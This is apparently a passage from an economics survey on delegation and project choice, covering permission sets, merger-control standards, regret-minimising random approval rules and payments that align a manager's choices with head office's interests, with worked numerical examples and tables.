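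### A worked example

Let $u$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $v$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, independently, with $\alpha = 0$ and a Poisson number of projects averaging $\mu$. The average excess over a threshold $r$ is

$$\int_r^1 \frac{v-r}{2}\,dv = \frac{(1-r)^2}{4},$$

so $r' = \mu(1-r)^2/4$. Dividing by $(1-r)^2$ shows that $1/(1-r)$ rises at the constant rate $\mu/4$. It starts at 1, so it equals $1 + \mu u/4$, and

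$$r(u) = \frac{\mu u}{4 + \mu u}.$$

When the expected number of projects is two, $r(1) = 2/6 = 1/3$. A project that gives the manager the maximum payoff is permitted only if it gives the company at least a third of its maximum payoff, while one that barely benefits the manager is permitted as long as the company doesn't lose from it.

Suppose the manager has one project worth 0.9 to itself and 0.2 to the company, and another worth 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to the company. If head office permits every project that benefits the company, the manager takes the first and the company gets 0.2. Under the best rule, the threshold at $u = 0.9$ is 0.31, so the first project is not allowed. The threshold at $u = 0.4$ is 0.17, so the manager takes the second project and the company gets 0.6. But if the manager has only the first project, the company gets nothing under this rule instead of 0.2.

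The principal's payoff under the best rule is $r(1)$, so no further integration is needed. For a project at the very top of the agent's ranking, the fallback is whatever the agent would do without it, and in the Poisson case this fallback gives the principal the same expected payoff as the whole rule. The payoff is therefore $\mu/(4+\mu)$. The table compares this with the naive rule, with the best single cutoff applied to all projects whatever their $u$, and with a fully informed principal.

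| Expected projects | Naive rule | Best single cutoff | Best threshold $r(u)$ | First best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.801 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.960 |

The naive rule is nearly good enough when one or two projects are expected, but it is poor when ten are, because the manager's choice among beneficial projects is unrelated to their value to the company, which gets 0.5 on average. Most of the improvement comes from refusing mediocre projects, and only a little from making the threshold depend on $u$. A company that can't measure how much its managers enjoy their projects therefore loses little by using one hurdle rate for all of them. At $\mu = 2$, the best single cutoff is 0.21.

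The drawback of the best rule is that it more often leaves the manager without a permitted project. When the expected number of projects is two, this happens 44% of the time, compared with 37% under the naive rule.

For large $\mu$, the principal falls short of the maximum by about $4/\mu$, compared with about $2/\mu$ for an informed principal. In the earlier problem, where the agent could withhold evidence but every project was on record, the shortfall shrank only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of projects. The default in that problem was a project the agent might like, whereas here it is to do nothing, which the agent always likes less than a permitted project.

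The assumption that $u$ is uniform does not affect the principal's payoff in this example. When $\alpha = 0$ and the two payoffs are independent, only the agent's ranking of projects matters, so any continuous distribution of $u$ gives the principal the same payoff.

### What makes the rule stricter or looser

In the Poisson case, the threshold rises at every $u > 0$ when the agent expects more projects (a higher $\mu$). As $\mu$ grows without limit, the principal permits only projects that are nearly perfect for it, and as $\mu$ shrinks to zero, the best rule approaches the naive one. More weight on the agent's interests lowers the threshold at every $u > 0$.

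For other distributions, Armstrong and Vickers prove weaker versions of both results, about the overall share of projects permitted. These versions require some regularity conditions, and they give an example of what can go wrong without them. In the example, an agent usually has no projects but occasionally has two. The principal can ignore the cases with no projects, so it designs the rule for an agent with two. If the agent gets one extra project in every case, it usually has exactly one, so the principal should permit almost everything beneficial. The rule is then looser than before, even though the agent has more projects.

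The share of projects that the principal permits also depends on the correlation between the payoffs, as the ally principle would suggest. Armstrong and Vickers let $v$ follow an exponential distribution whose average depends on $u$, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\mu = 2$. If the average is 1 at every $u$, the principal permits a share $1/(1+2u)$ of projects, which is a third of those the agent likes most, at $u = 1$. If the average instead rises from 0.25 to 1.75 as $u$ goes from 0 to 1, solving the equation shows that the principal permits about half of the agent's favourite type. If it falls from 1.75 to 0.25, the share is about 1%.

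### Merger control

Armstrong and Vickers started from a dispute about merger policy. Regulators in most jurisdictions ask whether a merger would harm consumers, but many economists think they should ask whether it raises total welfare, the sum of consumers' gains and firms' profits. Farrell and Katz (2006), in *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust*, point out that this dispute confuses the goal of the whole system with the test an agency applies to each case. Total welfare can be the right goal without being the right test, because the merging parties decide which cases the agency sees. Lyons (2003), in *Could Politicians Be More Right Than Economists?*, had already raised the possibility that firms choose among several mergers.

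Suppose a firm can buy one of two rivals. Buying rival A would raise profits by \$8 million and cost consumers \$2 million, for a total gain of \$6 million. Buying rival B would raise profits by \$3 million and benefit consumers by \$5 million, for a total gain of \$8 million. Both mergers pass a total-welfare test, so the firm buys A, which is more profitable. A consumer-welfare test, which ignores profits, blocks A, so the firm buys B and total welfare is \$2 million higher. But if only A is for sale, the consumer-welfare test blocks a merger that would have raised total welfare by \$6 million. If A is always available, the consumer-welfare test gives higher total welfare on average when B is available more than three quarters of the time.

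In the model, $u$ is the gain in profit, $v$ is the gain to consumers, and a regulator who wants total welfare has $\alpha = 1$. With the uniform distributions from the worked example, the differential equation becomes

$$r' = \frac{\mu(1-r)^2}{4} - 1.$$

If $\mu = 4$, the right-hand side is zero at $r = 0$, so the threshold starts at zero and stays there. The best permission set is therefore a pure consumer-welfare test, which permits exactly the mergers that don't harm consumers, even though the regulator cares just as much about profits.

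| Test, with four mergers expected | Consumers | Firm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.112 | 0.725 | 0.838 |
| Consumer welfare | 0.432 | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| First best | 0.492 | 0.602 | 1.094 |

The consumer test recovers more than 60% of what the total-welfare test loses, even though a merger goes ahead under it only 86% of the time, compared with 95% under the total-welfare test.

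The match is exact at four mergers only because of the distributions chosen here; for a general weight $\alpha$ it occurs at $\mu = 4\alpha$. With one expected merger, the total-welfare test does better than the consumer test, 0.426 against 0.410, and the best threshold is only slightly better, at 0.437. The two tests do equally well at about 1.4 expected mergers. With ten, even the consumer test is too lenient, and a merger with the highest possible profit should have to benefit consumers by at least 0.36. A regulator using this argument therefore needs some idea of how many alternatives firms typically have, although it never sees them.

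It also needs to know where the benefits of mergers come from. As Farrell and Katz observe, if mergers save only fixed costs, a merger between competitors can't benefit consumers. A consumer test would block every such merger, including those that raise total welfare.

### Tougher standards for larger mergers

The mergers in this model all come from the same distribution, so the regulator has no reason to treat potential partners differently. In *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, Nocke and Whinston (2013) instead let a buyer merge with one of several rivals of different sizes. The authority wants to protect consumers but sees only the merger that the firms propose. Nocke and Whinston find that the authority should hold mergers with larger partners to a higher standard.

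The reason is that firms are biased toward proposing larger mergers. If two mergers would lead to the same price, they are equally good for consumers. In the model, both must then save the same amount per unit relative to the target's old cost. The larger target sells more units, so the saving is worth more to the firms that merge with it. Firms therefore propose the larger merger whenever it is better for consumers than the smaller one, and sometimes when it is worse.

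The draft by Nocke and Whinston (2011) illustrates the bias with a four-firm example. The buyer has a quarter of the market, and the three possible targets have an eighth, a quarter and three eighths. If each merger left the price unchanged, consumers would be indifferent among the three, but the merging firms' joint profits would rise by 0.01 with the smallest target, 0.02 with the middle one and 0.03 with the largest.

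Each merger in the example is feasible with probability 3/4, and small cost savings are more likely than large ones. Under the best policy, the authority accepts the smallest merger if it does not harm consumers, the middle one only if consumer surplus rises by at least about 2%, and the largest only if it rises by at least about 4%. These standards come from the same indifference condition as before: the weakest merger the authority accepts with a given target should be worth as much to consumers as what the firms would propose instead.

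This policy achieves 90.3% of the gain a fully informed authority could achieve, compared with 79.8% for a policy of accepting anything that doesn't harm consumers. The advantage depends heavily on how common large savings are. When every level of saving in the range is equally likely, the figures are 94.1% and 93.7%, a difference that hardly justifies a complicated policy.

The best policy can also look perverse, because it can require the authority to block a merger that is better for consumers than one it would accept. In another example from the draft, a small merger is always available. It raises both profits and consumer surplus by 5 with probability 0.9, and by 1 otherwise. Suppose the firms propose a large merger that would raise profits by 4.9 and consumer surplus by 3.5. They would have preferred the small merger if it were worth 5, so it must be worth only 1, and the authority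 should accept the large one. Now suppose the large merger saves a little more, so that it raises profits by 5.5 and consumer surplus by 4. The firms would propose this version whatever the small merger was worth, so the authority should refuse it in favor of the small merger, which is worth 4.6 to consumers on average. Nocke and Whinston give a condition that rules out such reversals, and their four-firm example satisfies it.

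The authority can rank mergers by size with the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of all firms' squared market shares. If shares did not otherwise change, a merger between firms with shares $s_0$ and $s_k$ would raise the index by $2s_0s_k$. The standard should be tougher for mergers with a larger increase, and under additional conditions this remains true when the authority also counts profits.

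Even when firms have no choice of merger, there is reason to be wary of large ones. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct‐Firm Oligopoly*, find that larger merging parties need larger cost savings just to avoid harming consumers. The same article confirms how much the argument for refusing beneficial mergers depends on firms having a choice. If each firm can take part in at most one potential merger, an authority can judge every proposal on its immediate effects and still do as well as possible over time. Nocke and Whinston (2020), in *Concentration Screens for Horizontal Mergers*, also argue for screening mergers by the change in the concentration index instead of its level.

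### When a permission set is the best rule

Suppose head office asks the manager for a list of all available projects, instead of a single proposal, and promises to pick from it by an announced rule, but can check only the project it picks. Armstrong and Vickers show that the list doesn't help head office, for much the same reason that rules based on unchecked reports are equivalent to menus. The manager can pad the list with whatever invented projects the rule requires, and so gets its favourite available project from a fixed set. A permission set is therefore the best deterministic rule when the principal can verify only the chosen project, though random approval can sometimes do better.

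The answer changes if the principal can easily inspect every project on the list, so that the agent can hide projects but not invent them. If head office knows that the manager has exactly two projects, it can refuse to fund either unless it sees both, and then pick the better one. With the uniform distributions from the worked example and $\alpha = 0$, this gives the company the first best of 0.417, compared with 0.387 from the best permission set and 0.375 from permitting every beneficial project.

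But if the company demands two projects, it gets nothing when the manager has only one. The permission set designed for two projects would still bring it 0.244 on average in that case. Once the chance of having only one project exceeds about 11%, the company does better with the permission set.

An agent may also be able to create decoy projects. Armstrong and Vickers imagine a firm that has one real merger in mind and constructs another, slightly worse for everybody, only to add it to the list. Inspection wouldn't expose the decoy, because the firm really could carry out that merger. Under a permission set, the firm has no reason to construct a decoy, because it gains nothing by adding a worse option to its own choices.

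## Random approval and proposals of several projects

Under a permission set, each project is either certain to be approved or certain to be refused. Armstrong and Vickers show by example that a principal can sometimes do better by leaving approval to chance. Suppose a manager has two projects but can propose only one. Each is equally likely to be good for the company, with $(u,v) = (0.5, 1)$, or poor, with $(0.9, 0.1)$. If head office approves everything, the manager proposes a poor project whenever there is one, and the company's expected payoff is 0.325. If head office approves only good projects, the company gets 1 unless both projects are poor, so its expected payoff is 0.75.

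Suppose head office also approves poor projects half the time. A manager with one project of each kind gets 0.5 by proposing the good one and $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ by proposing the poor one, so the manager still proposes the good one. A quarter of the time, the manager has two poor projects and can now propose one of them. This adds $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.0125$ to the company's payoff, bringing it to 0.7625. Head office could get 0.764 by raising the approval chance to 5/9, where a manager with one project of each kind is indifferent between proposing the two.

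*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a short note inspired by Armstrong and Vickers's working paper, explains how head office gains from random approval. Head office can't pay for a good proposal, so it makes the poor one less attractive by sometimes rejecting it, even though this loses the project's value.

Random approval doesn't always help the company. If head office approves a project $(u,v)$ with probability $q$, proposing it is worth $qu$ to the manager and $qv$ to the company. In the Poisson model of the previous section, with $\alpha = 0$, whatever the manager would otherwise have proposed is worth $r(qu)$ to the company on average, so a chance of approval helps only if $qv > r(qu)$. In the worked example, the threshold $r(u) = \mu u/(4+\mu u)$ is concave and $r(0) = 0$, so $r(qu) \ge q\,r(u)$. A refused project has $v < r(u)$, so $r(qu) > qv$. Giving any one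 kind of refused project a chance of approval would therefore lower the company's payoff.

Suppose instead that $u$ is uniform on $[0.5, 1]$, so that the manager gets at least 0.5 from any project. Head office can then take each project that benefits the company but would otherwise be refused, and approve it with probability $0.5/u$. Proposing such a project gives the manager an expected payoff of exactly 0.5, which is no more than any permitted project gives, so the manager proposes one only when no permitted project is available. If the manager has two projects on average, this raises the company's payoff from 0.333 to about 0.339. The gain is small here, but random approval can matter much more to a principal who has no idea which projects the agent might have.

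### Minimising worst-case regret

Guo and Shmaya, in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study such a principal. It may be facing a type of decision for the first time, or overseeing many decisions that have little in common, like a university that hires in every field. The principal knows only that each project gives the agent between $\underline u$ and 1 and the principal between $\underline v$ and 1. As in Armstrong and Vickers's model, it can verify any project the agent proposes but can't see the others, and if it rejects everything, both get zero.

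The principal's regret is the payoff it would get from its favourite available project minus its expected payoff from the rule's selection. The principal looks for the rule that minimizes the largest possible regret over all the sets of projects the agent might have.

Take $\underline v = 0$, and suppose first that the principal must approve or refuse each project for certain. Consider a project that gives the agent 1 and the principal 1/2. If the principal approves it, an agent who also has a project with payoffs $(\underline u, 1)$ will hide that one, and the principal's regret is 1/2. If the principal refuses it, it may be the only project, and regret is again 1/2. So no deterministic rule can guarantee regret below 1/2. Approving exactly the projects with $v \ge 1/2$ guarantees regret of at most 1/2, since the principal then never forgoes more than that.

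### The two-tier rule for single proposals

With lotteries, the principal can choose a probability $q$ of approving a project $(1, v)$. If $q > \underline u$, an agent who also has $(\underline u, 1)$ prefers to hide it, and regret is at least $1 - v$. If $q \le \underline u$ and $(1,v)$ is the only project, regret is at least $(1-\underline u)v$. The principal can't avoid the smaller of these two numbers, and it is largest when they are equal, at $v = 1/(2-\underline u)$. No rule can therefore guarantee less than

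$$R_1 = \frac{1-\underline u}{2-\underline u}.$$

If even the worst project gives the principal more than $1/(2-\underline u)$, the principal should approve everything, and its maximum regret is $1-\underline v$.

Otherwise, the best rule has two tiers. The principal approves a project for certain if $v \ge 1 - R_1$, and with probability $\underline u/u$ if $v$ is lower. Any bottom-tier project then gives the agent an expected payoff of exactly $\underline u$, so an agent with a top-tier project is willing to propose it. Regret in that case is at most $R_1$. If the agent has only bottom-tier projects, it is indifferent among them and can propose the one best for the principal. Regret is then at most $(1-\underline u)v$, which is below $R_1$ because $v$ is below the threshold.

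In the running example, the production line is worth 0.9 to the company and 0.3 to the manager, and the warehouse is worth 0.4 and 0.7. If 0.3 is the least a manager can get from any project, the threshold is 0.59, and head office approves the warehouse with probability $0.3/0.7$, or 43%. The manager then expects 0.3 from proposing either project and is therefore just willing to propose the line. If only the warehouse is available, the company expects 0.17 instead of the zero it would get by refusing.

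In the bottom tier, a project is less likely to be approved the more the agent gains from it. With $\underline u = 0.5$, a project worth 0.6 to the agent and 0.4 to the company has a 5/6 chance of approval, so the company expects 0.33 from it. A project worth 1 to the agent and 0.6 to the company has only a 1/2 chance, so the company expects 0.30. In the top tier, the agent's payoff $u$ does not affect approval, whereas Armstrong and Vickers's threshold depends on $u$ throughout. The top-tier threshold is well above zero, which Guo and Shmaya offer as another possible reason for high hurdle rates.

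When $\underline u = 0$, the lottery does not help the principal. The agent may have a project that is worth almost nothing to it but is very valuable to the principal, and it would be tempted to hide that project if one it likes better had any chance of approval.

### Proposing several projects

Suppose the agent may propose any number of projects. With deterministic rules, this doesn't reduce worst-case regret, because the only way to get $(\underline u, 1)$ onto the agent's list is still to refuse $(1, 1/2)$ when the agent proposes it alone. Combining lists with lotteries cuts regret by half, even at $\underline u = 0$.

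For example, suppose the agent has projects $(1, 1/2)$ and $(0, 1)$. The principal promises to approve $(1, 1/2)$ half the time if the agent proposes it alone, and to toss a coin between the two projects if the agent proposes both. The agent gets 1/2 either way, so it is willing to propose both. The principal then approves $(0, 1)$ in the half of cases where it would otherwise have rejected the proposal and left both parties with nothing. If only $(1, 1/2)$ exists, the principal gets 1/4 out of a possible 1/2. If both exist, it gets 3/4 out of a possible 1. Regret is 1/4 in each case.

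The general rule works as follows:

1. For each project, the principal announces the probability of approving it if the agent proposes it alone.
2. If the agent proposes several, the principal works out what the agent could have expected from proposing each one alone, and promises it the largest of these amounts.
3. The principal then randomises over the proposed projects, and possibly rejection, in the way that is best for itself while giving the agent exactly what it promised.

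Adding a project to the list can't lower the largest of these amounts, so the agent never gains by hiding one.

It remains to choose the probabilities in the first step. Let $q$ be the chance of approving $(1,v)$ alone. If the agent also has $(\underline u, 1)$, the principal must pick $(1,v)$ with a probability $m$ high enough that $\underline u + m(1-\underline u) \ge q$. Regret is $(1-q)v$ when $(1,v)$ is the only project and $m(1-v)$ when both are available. Raising $q$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the best $q$ makes them equal, and both come to

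$$\frac{(1-\underline u)\,v(1-v)}{1-\underline u v}.$$

The principal has to prepare for the $v$ at which this is largest. With $\underline v = 0$, the maximum is

$$R_2 = \frac{(1-\underline u)\left(2-\underline u-2\sqrt{1-\underline u}\right)}{\underline u^2},$$

which approaches 1/4 as $\underline u$ approaches zero. Guo and Shmaya prove that the rule keeps regret at or below $R_2$ for every set of projects, including long lists.

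| Agent's lowest payoff | Deterministic rules | Lottery, one proposal | Lottery, several proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.215 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.172 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.111 |

When $\underline u = \underline v = 0$, the principal approves a lone project for certain if $v \ge 3/4$, and otherwise with probability $1/(4(1-v))$. Suppose the manager values the warehouse at 0.9 instead of 0.7. Proposed alone, the warehouse has a 42% chance of approval, so proposing it gives the manager an expected payoff of 0.375. The line would be approved for certain, but it is worth only 0.3 to the manager. If the manager proposes both, head office therefore matches the 0.375 by choosing the warehouse with probability 1/8 and the line otherwise. The company's expected payoff is then 0.84.

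Under the rule for single proposals, head office would have refused the warehouse outright and got the line for certain, worth 0.9. The rule with the better guarantee therefore does worse here, although it does better when the warehouse is the only project, giving the company 0.17 instead of nothing.

This rule sometimes selects a project other than the principal's favourite among those proposed. For example, an outsider looking through a university's shortlists for a deanship should find that the university sometimes chose the search committee's favourite over its own.

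### Why two proposals are enough

The agent needs to propose only two projects, the one that determines its promised payoff and the principal's favourite. The agent's payoff doesn't change, because the list still includes the project that would give it the most if proposed alone. The principal gets what it would have got if only these two projects had been available, and the rule limits regret to $R_2$ in that case too. Its favourite project is on the list, so its regret is also the same. A third proposal therefore can't improve the guarantee.

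Proposing several projects can still help in particular cases. Suppose $\underline u = \underline v = 0$ and the agent has projects with payoffs $(1, 0.3)$, $(0.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.3, 0.85)$, where the agent's payoff comes first. The first project determines the expected payoff promised to the agent, 0.357. If the agent proposes only that project and the principal's favourite, $(0.1, 0.9)$, the principal has to choose the first 29% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.73. If the agent proposes all three, the principal can combine the first with $(0.3, 0.85)$, which gives the agent more than the principal's favourite does. The principal then has to choose the first project only 8% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.81. Three proposals are always enough to get the full benefit, because the best lottery never needs more than two projects and a third proposal is needed only to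 determine the promise.

### Is worst-case regret a sensible aim?

When $\underline v = 0$, the more familiar cautious criterion, maximising the principal's worst-case payoff, cannot distinguish between rules. The agent may have no worthwhile project, so the worst payoff is zero under every rule. Regret, by contrast, counts only losses that better information could have prevented.

A principal who has some idea of the number of projects can do much worse by ignoring it. In the previous section's worked example, where $u$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the regret-minimising rule for single proposals approves projects with $v \ge 1/2$. With ten expected projects, the company would get 0.688, close to the 0.714 from the best threshold. With two, it would get 0.295, less than the 0.316 from approving everything beneficial. With fifty, it would get 0.75 when 0.926 was possible.

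When $\underline u = 0$, the rule for several proposals approves a lone project that is nearly worthless to the principal about a quarter of the time. The principal gains almost nothing from this when there is no alternative, and loses up to a quarter of the maximum payoff when there is a good one. The principal could instead refuse every lone project worth less than 1/4 and still keep regret at or below 1/4. Guo and Shmaya single out the more generous rule because the agent likes it best among the undominated rules with the smallest worst-case regret.

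The principal in this model assumes the worst about the agent's projects but averages over its own coin tosses. A principal who assumed the worst about the coin too would gain nothing from tossing it, and would be back at 1/2.

### Hidden options with a known prior

In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li give the principal a prior and let the agent disclose any subset of its options. For tractability, they assume that the possible sets of options are nested, so that of any two sets, one contains the other. The promised payoff must never fall as the agent discloses more options, since otherwise the agent would disclose fewer. This and a minimum payoff for an agent who discloses nothing are the only constraints on what the principal can promise.

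Suppose the manager always has the warehouse, worth 0.9 to the manager and 0.4 to the company, and with probability $\pi$ also has the line, worth 0.3 to the manager and 0.9 to the company. A head office that could see the options would build the line whenever it was available and the warehouse otherwise. The manager's payoff would then fall from 0.9 to 0.3 as the options improved, so the manager would hide the line. Gan and Li prove that the head office then does best by promising the manager the same payoff in both cases. More generally, the principal either does what it would do with full information or promises the same payoff across a range of option sets. There are at most as many of these constant-payoff ranges as there are ranges where the manager's full-information payoff falls.

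In this example, the best promise depends on $\pi$:

- If the manager has the line more than about 35% of the time, head office should promise 0.3. It approves the warehouse a third of the time when it is the only option and always builds the line when it can.
- If the line is rarer than that, head office should promise 0.9 and always build the warehouse.

Unless $\pi$ is at the borderline, head office never wants to randomise between the two projects when the manager has both. A regret-minimising head office that knew these were the only two possibilities, but didn't know $\pi$, would promise about 0.51. It would approve the warehouse 57% of the time when the manager proposed it alone and choose it 35% of the time when the manager proposed both. Its regret would be 0.17 in either case. The compromise between the two sides' favourites therefore protects head office against not knowing $\pi$.

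Gan and Li also show that their rules are exactly the undominated ones. Every other rule has an alternative that does at least as well under every prior and strictly better under some. A principal without a prior can therefore discard most rules without aiming to minimize worst-case regret. In the example, every constant promise between 0.3 and 0.9 remains, and the principal needs a prior or a criterion such as regret to choose among them.

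The hidden options can also be tests. Suppose a regulator wants to approve only good products, 30% of products are good, and only the firm knows how accurate a test it can run. A test that is right 70% of the time passes 42% of products, and a perfect test passes 30%. If the regulator approved every product that passed the best available test, a firm with a perfect test would gain by offering a less accurate one. Under the best rule, all firms whose tests are at least 70% accurate have the same overall chance of approval. The regulator still benefits from a better test because more of those approvals can go to good products.

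The assumption of nested options is restrictive for ordinary project choice. If one manager can propose the warehouse or the line and another can propose the warehouse or the cheap lease, neither manager's set of projects contains the other's. Guo and Shmaya's results cover any finite set of projects, which is an advantage of giving up the prior.

### When the decision is an amount

Lotteries can also help when every option is available and the principal doesn't know how likely different circumstances are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to Holmström's problem of choosing a single number. In the earlier spending example, suppose the manager wants to spend $b$ more than the company's ideal amount $\theta$, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between actual spending and its own ideal. Head office knows $b$ but now has no prior over $\theta$.

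With amounts measured in millions, the best deterministic rule has a worst-case loss of $\min\{b^2, 1/4\}$. Head office gives the manager full discretion if $b \le 1/2$ and fixes spending at half a million otherwise. A more elaborate rule doesn't help, because any rule that responds to the manager's information lets the manager overspend by the full $b$ in some circumstances.

At $b = 1/2$, a simple lottery reduces the worst-case loss from 1/4 to 3/16. With probability 1/3, head office fixes spending at a quarter of a million, and otherwise it lets the manager choose any amount between half a million and a million. Mixing the two evens out the losses, because the fixed amount does badly when the company should spend a lot and the range does badly when it should spend little.

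The best rule uses risk to keep the manager honest. Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the average amount after a report of $\theta$, and $\tau(\theta)$ its variance. If a higher report brings the average closer to what the manager wants, it must also bring more risk, or the manager would exaggerate. Honest reporting requires

$$\tau'(\theta) = 2\big(\theta + b - \mu(\theta)\big)\mu'(\theta).$$

The company's expected loss is $(\mu-\theta)^2 + \tau$. Keeping this equal across circumstances, so that none is worse than the rest, gives $\mu' = (\mu - \theta)/b$. Above $\theta = 1-b$, the manager wants more than the company could ever want, so the rule stops responding and the average stays at $1 - b/2$. Solving backwards from there gives the amount for the lowest report, which carries no risk:

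$$a_0 = b\left(1 - \tfrac12 e^{\,1-1/b}\right).$$

The worst-case loss is $a_0^2$. At $b = 1/2$, this is about 0.166, so the typical error in the worst case falls from \$500,000 to \$408,000. At $b = 0.1$, the error falls only from \$100,000 to \$99,994, so randomising barely helps. For this value of $b$, the \$0.9 million ceiling from the previous section gives the same worst-case loss as full discretion.

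Head office can always let the manager choose $a_0$, rule out a range of amounts just above it, and offer a higher range with random limits. The gap is necessary because even the manager who wants to spend the least would like to spend slightly more than $a_0$. He and colleagues show that a two-stage approval process can implement this rule. Head office randomly draws and announces the lowest amount in the higher range, and the manager either takes the default or applies for more. A second lottery then determines whether the application succeeds. The rule remains optimal if head office knows only that the manager's bias lies between 0 and $b$.

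*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), which He and colleagues' work absorbed, allows the disagreement to vary with circumstances. If the disagreement starts small and grows with $\theta$, the principal can give the agent its ideal amount at low $\theta$ without a lottery. But if the agent responds too little to circumstances, the principal may have to randomise even where the two agree completely, because a guaranteed middling amount would attract agents who should report something more extreme.

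McGovern and colleagues also find that linking several similar decisions does not help a principal who knows nothing about how the circumstances are distributed or related. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result, mentioned earlier, relies on there being many independent decisions, so a manager who calls every warehouse exceptional looks suspicious. But if every decision might depend on one common circumstance, ten decisions may provide no more information than one.

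### Can a principal commit to a lottery?

Like a fixed threshold, a random rule requires head office to refuse some proposals it would like to accept. With a random rule, outsiders also can't easily tell from one refusal whether head office followed the rule.

Guo and Shmaya reply that organisations can create approval probabilities without tossing coins. They cite a hypothetical case from Marc Ross's 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee sees several ways to cut a heater's energy costs but can advocate only one. Division headquarters decides on projects under \$1 million. Projects between \$1 million and \$10 million go to a corporate committee and need enthusiastic support from several managers. Projects that only cut costs rarely get such support, so the employee proposes a small project.

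The example makes it plausible that larger projects are less likely to be approved, but it is weak evidence that companies commit to lotteries. The committee may simply be judging the proposals, and an employee who can predict its judgement doesn't face a lottery.

A principal also needs many past decisions to build a reputation for randomising honestly, and a principal with that much experience might be expected to have a prior. Guo and Shmaya answer that the past decisions needn't resemble the new one. Employees can check from unrelated proposals that the company refuses about as often as it promised, but head office learns little about a new technology from those proposals.

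Accepting lists of projects requires a stronger commitment, because the principal must sometimes choose a worse project when a better one is on the list. If the principal can commit to refusing proposals but not to choosing the worse project, the agent gains nothing by adding the principal's favourite to the list. The smallest worst-case regret is then the same as with single proposals. When $\underline u = \underline v = 0$, it is 1/2, compared with 1/4 under the stronger commitment. If the principal can't commit to refusing proposals either, the agent proposes only its own favourite and always gets it.

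## Paying the agent to report truthfully

A principal that rejects projects at random to keep its agent honest sometimes ends up with no project. If it can pay the agent, it may not need these random rejections. Let $t_i$ be the payment that the agent receives if project $i$ goes ahead, so that the agent gets $u_i + t_i$ and the principal gets $v_i - t_i$. How much payment helps depends mostly on what the principal knows about $u$ and whether it can ever measure $v$.

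### Compensating the agent for a project it likes less

Suppose head office knows that the manager gets 0.3 from the production line and 0.7 from the warehouse, but doesn't know what either would return to the company. It offers the manager 0.4 for building the line. The manager now gets 0.7 either way and has no reason to lie about the returns. Head office can therefore ask for them and pick the project that leaves it with more after the payment. The line returns 0.9, of which head office keeps 0.5, and the warehouse returns 0.4, so head office builds the line and is 0.1 better off than if it had followed the manager's original advice.

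For any number of projects, the payments that equalise the agent's total are

$$t_i = \max_j u_j - u_i.$$

The requirement that the agent report truthfully determines only the differences between the payments. Their level depends on limited liability, which rules out negative payments, so the cheapest scheme pays nothing for the agent's favourite project. *Buying Opinions* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about an expert who must first gather the information. If the expert's outside option is poor enough, the principal should set the smallest payment in each state of the world to zero.

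After the payment, the principal's payoff from project $i$ is $(v_i + u_i) - \max_j u_j$. The last term is the same for every project, so the principal picks the project with the highest combined payoff. That isn't always the project it would have picked if it didn't have to pay the agent. If the line returned only 0.7, head office would keep 0.3 after the payment and would rather build the warehouse.

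In the uniform example with two projects, the highest combined payoff averages 37/30. The agent always gets as much as its favourite project would give it, which averages 2/3, and the principal gets the remaining 17/30.

| Rule | Principal | Agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses, no payments | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Cutoff at 1/2, with evidence | 0.563 | 0.583 | 1.146 |
| Equalising payments | 0.567 | 0.667 | 1.233 |
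| Informed principal, no payments | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.167 |

The payments average only 0.05, but they raise the average return of the chosen project from 0.5 to 0.617. Limited liability hurts the principal mainly by preventing it from charging the agent for projects the agent enjoys. If the principal could charge for them, and the agent's outside option were worth no more than zero, the principal could keep the total surplus of 1.233.

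The scheme is fragile because it leaves the manager exactly indifferent between the warehouse and the line. If head office thinks the warehouse is worth 0.69 to the manager instead of 0.7, it offers 0.39 for the line, and the manager will say whatever gets the warehouse built. If it offers 0.41, the manager will always argue for the line. Either way, head office learns nothing about the returns from the manager's reports. If head office can measure returns later, it can give the manager a reason to report truthfully by paying him or her a small share of them. Otherwise it has to rely on the manager telling the truth when there is nothing to gain from lying, as many people do in experiments.

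### Price lists

Head office rarely knows exactly how much a manager would enjoy a project. If it also can't measure the returns, even afterwards, its contract reduces to a price list with one payment for each project, for the same reason that rules without payments reduce to menus. The manager can say anything, so for any given project they will say whatever earns the highest payment, and only that payment matters. The manager then takes the project with the highest $u_i + t_i$, where $u_i$ is their enjoyment of project $i$ and $t_i$ is the payment for it.

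In the uniform example, a price list doesn't help the company. At any prices, the manager's choice gives no information about the returns, so the company expects 1/2 minus what it pays. The equalising scheme raised this to 0.567 only because head office knew the manager's tastes.

Prices can help when those tastes are informative. Recall the specialist in Khodabakhsh and colleagues' model, who agrees with the firm about two machines except for an extra bias $b$ towards the second. The firm could remove the bias completely by paying $b$ for the choice of the first machine. It would then make this payment half the time, at an average cost of $b/2$, while the bias itself costs only $b^2/2 - b^3/3$, which is always less. The best price leaves part of the bias in place:

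$$t = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{3b-1}{5}\right\}.$$

So the firm should pay nothing if the bias is below 1/3. At $b = 0.5$ it should pay 0.1, which raises its payoff from 0.583 to 0.590, whereas paying the full 0.5 would lower it to 0.417. The firm should pay so little because, even at the best payment, more than two thirds of the money goes to a specialist who would have chosen the first machine anyway. If the firm could charge the specialist's own budget for the second machine, it would avoid this problem.

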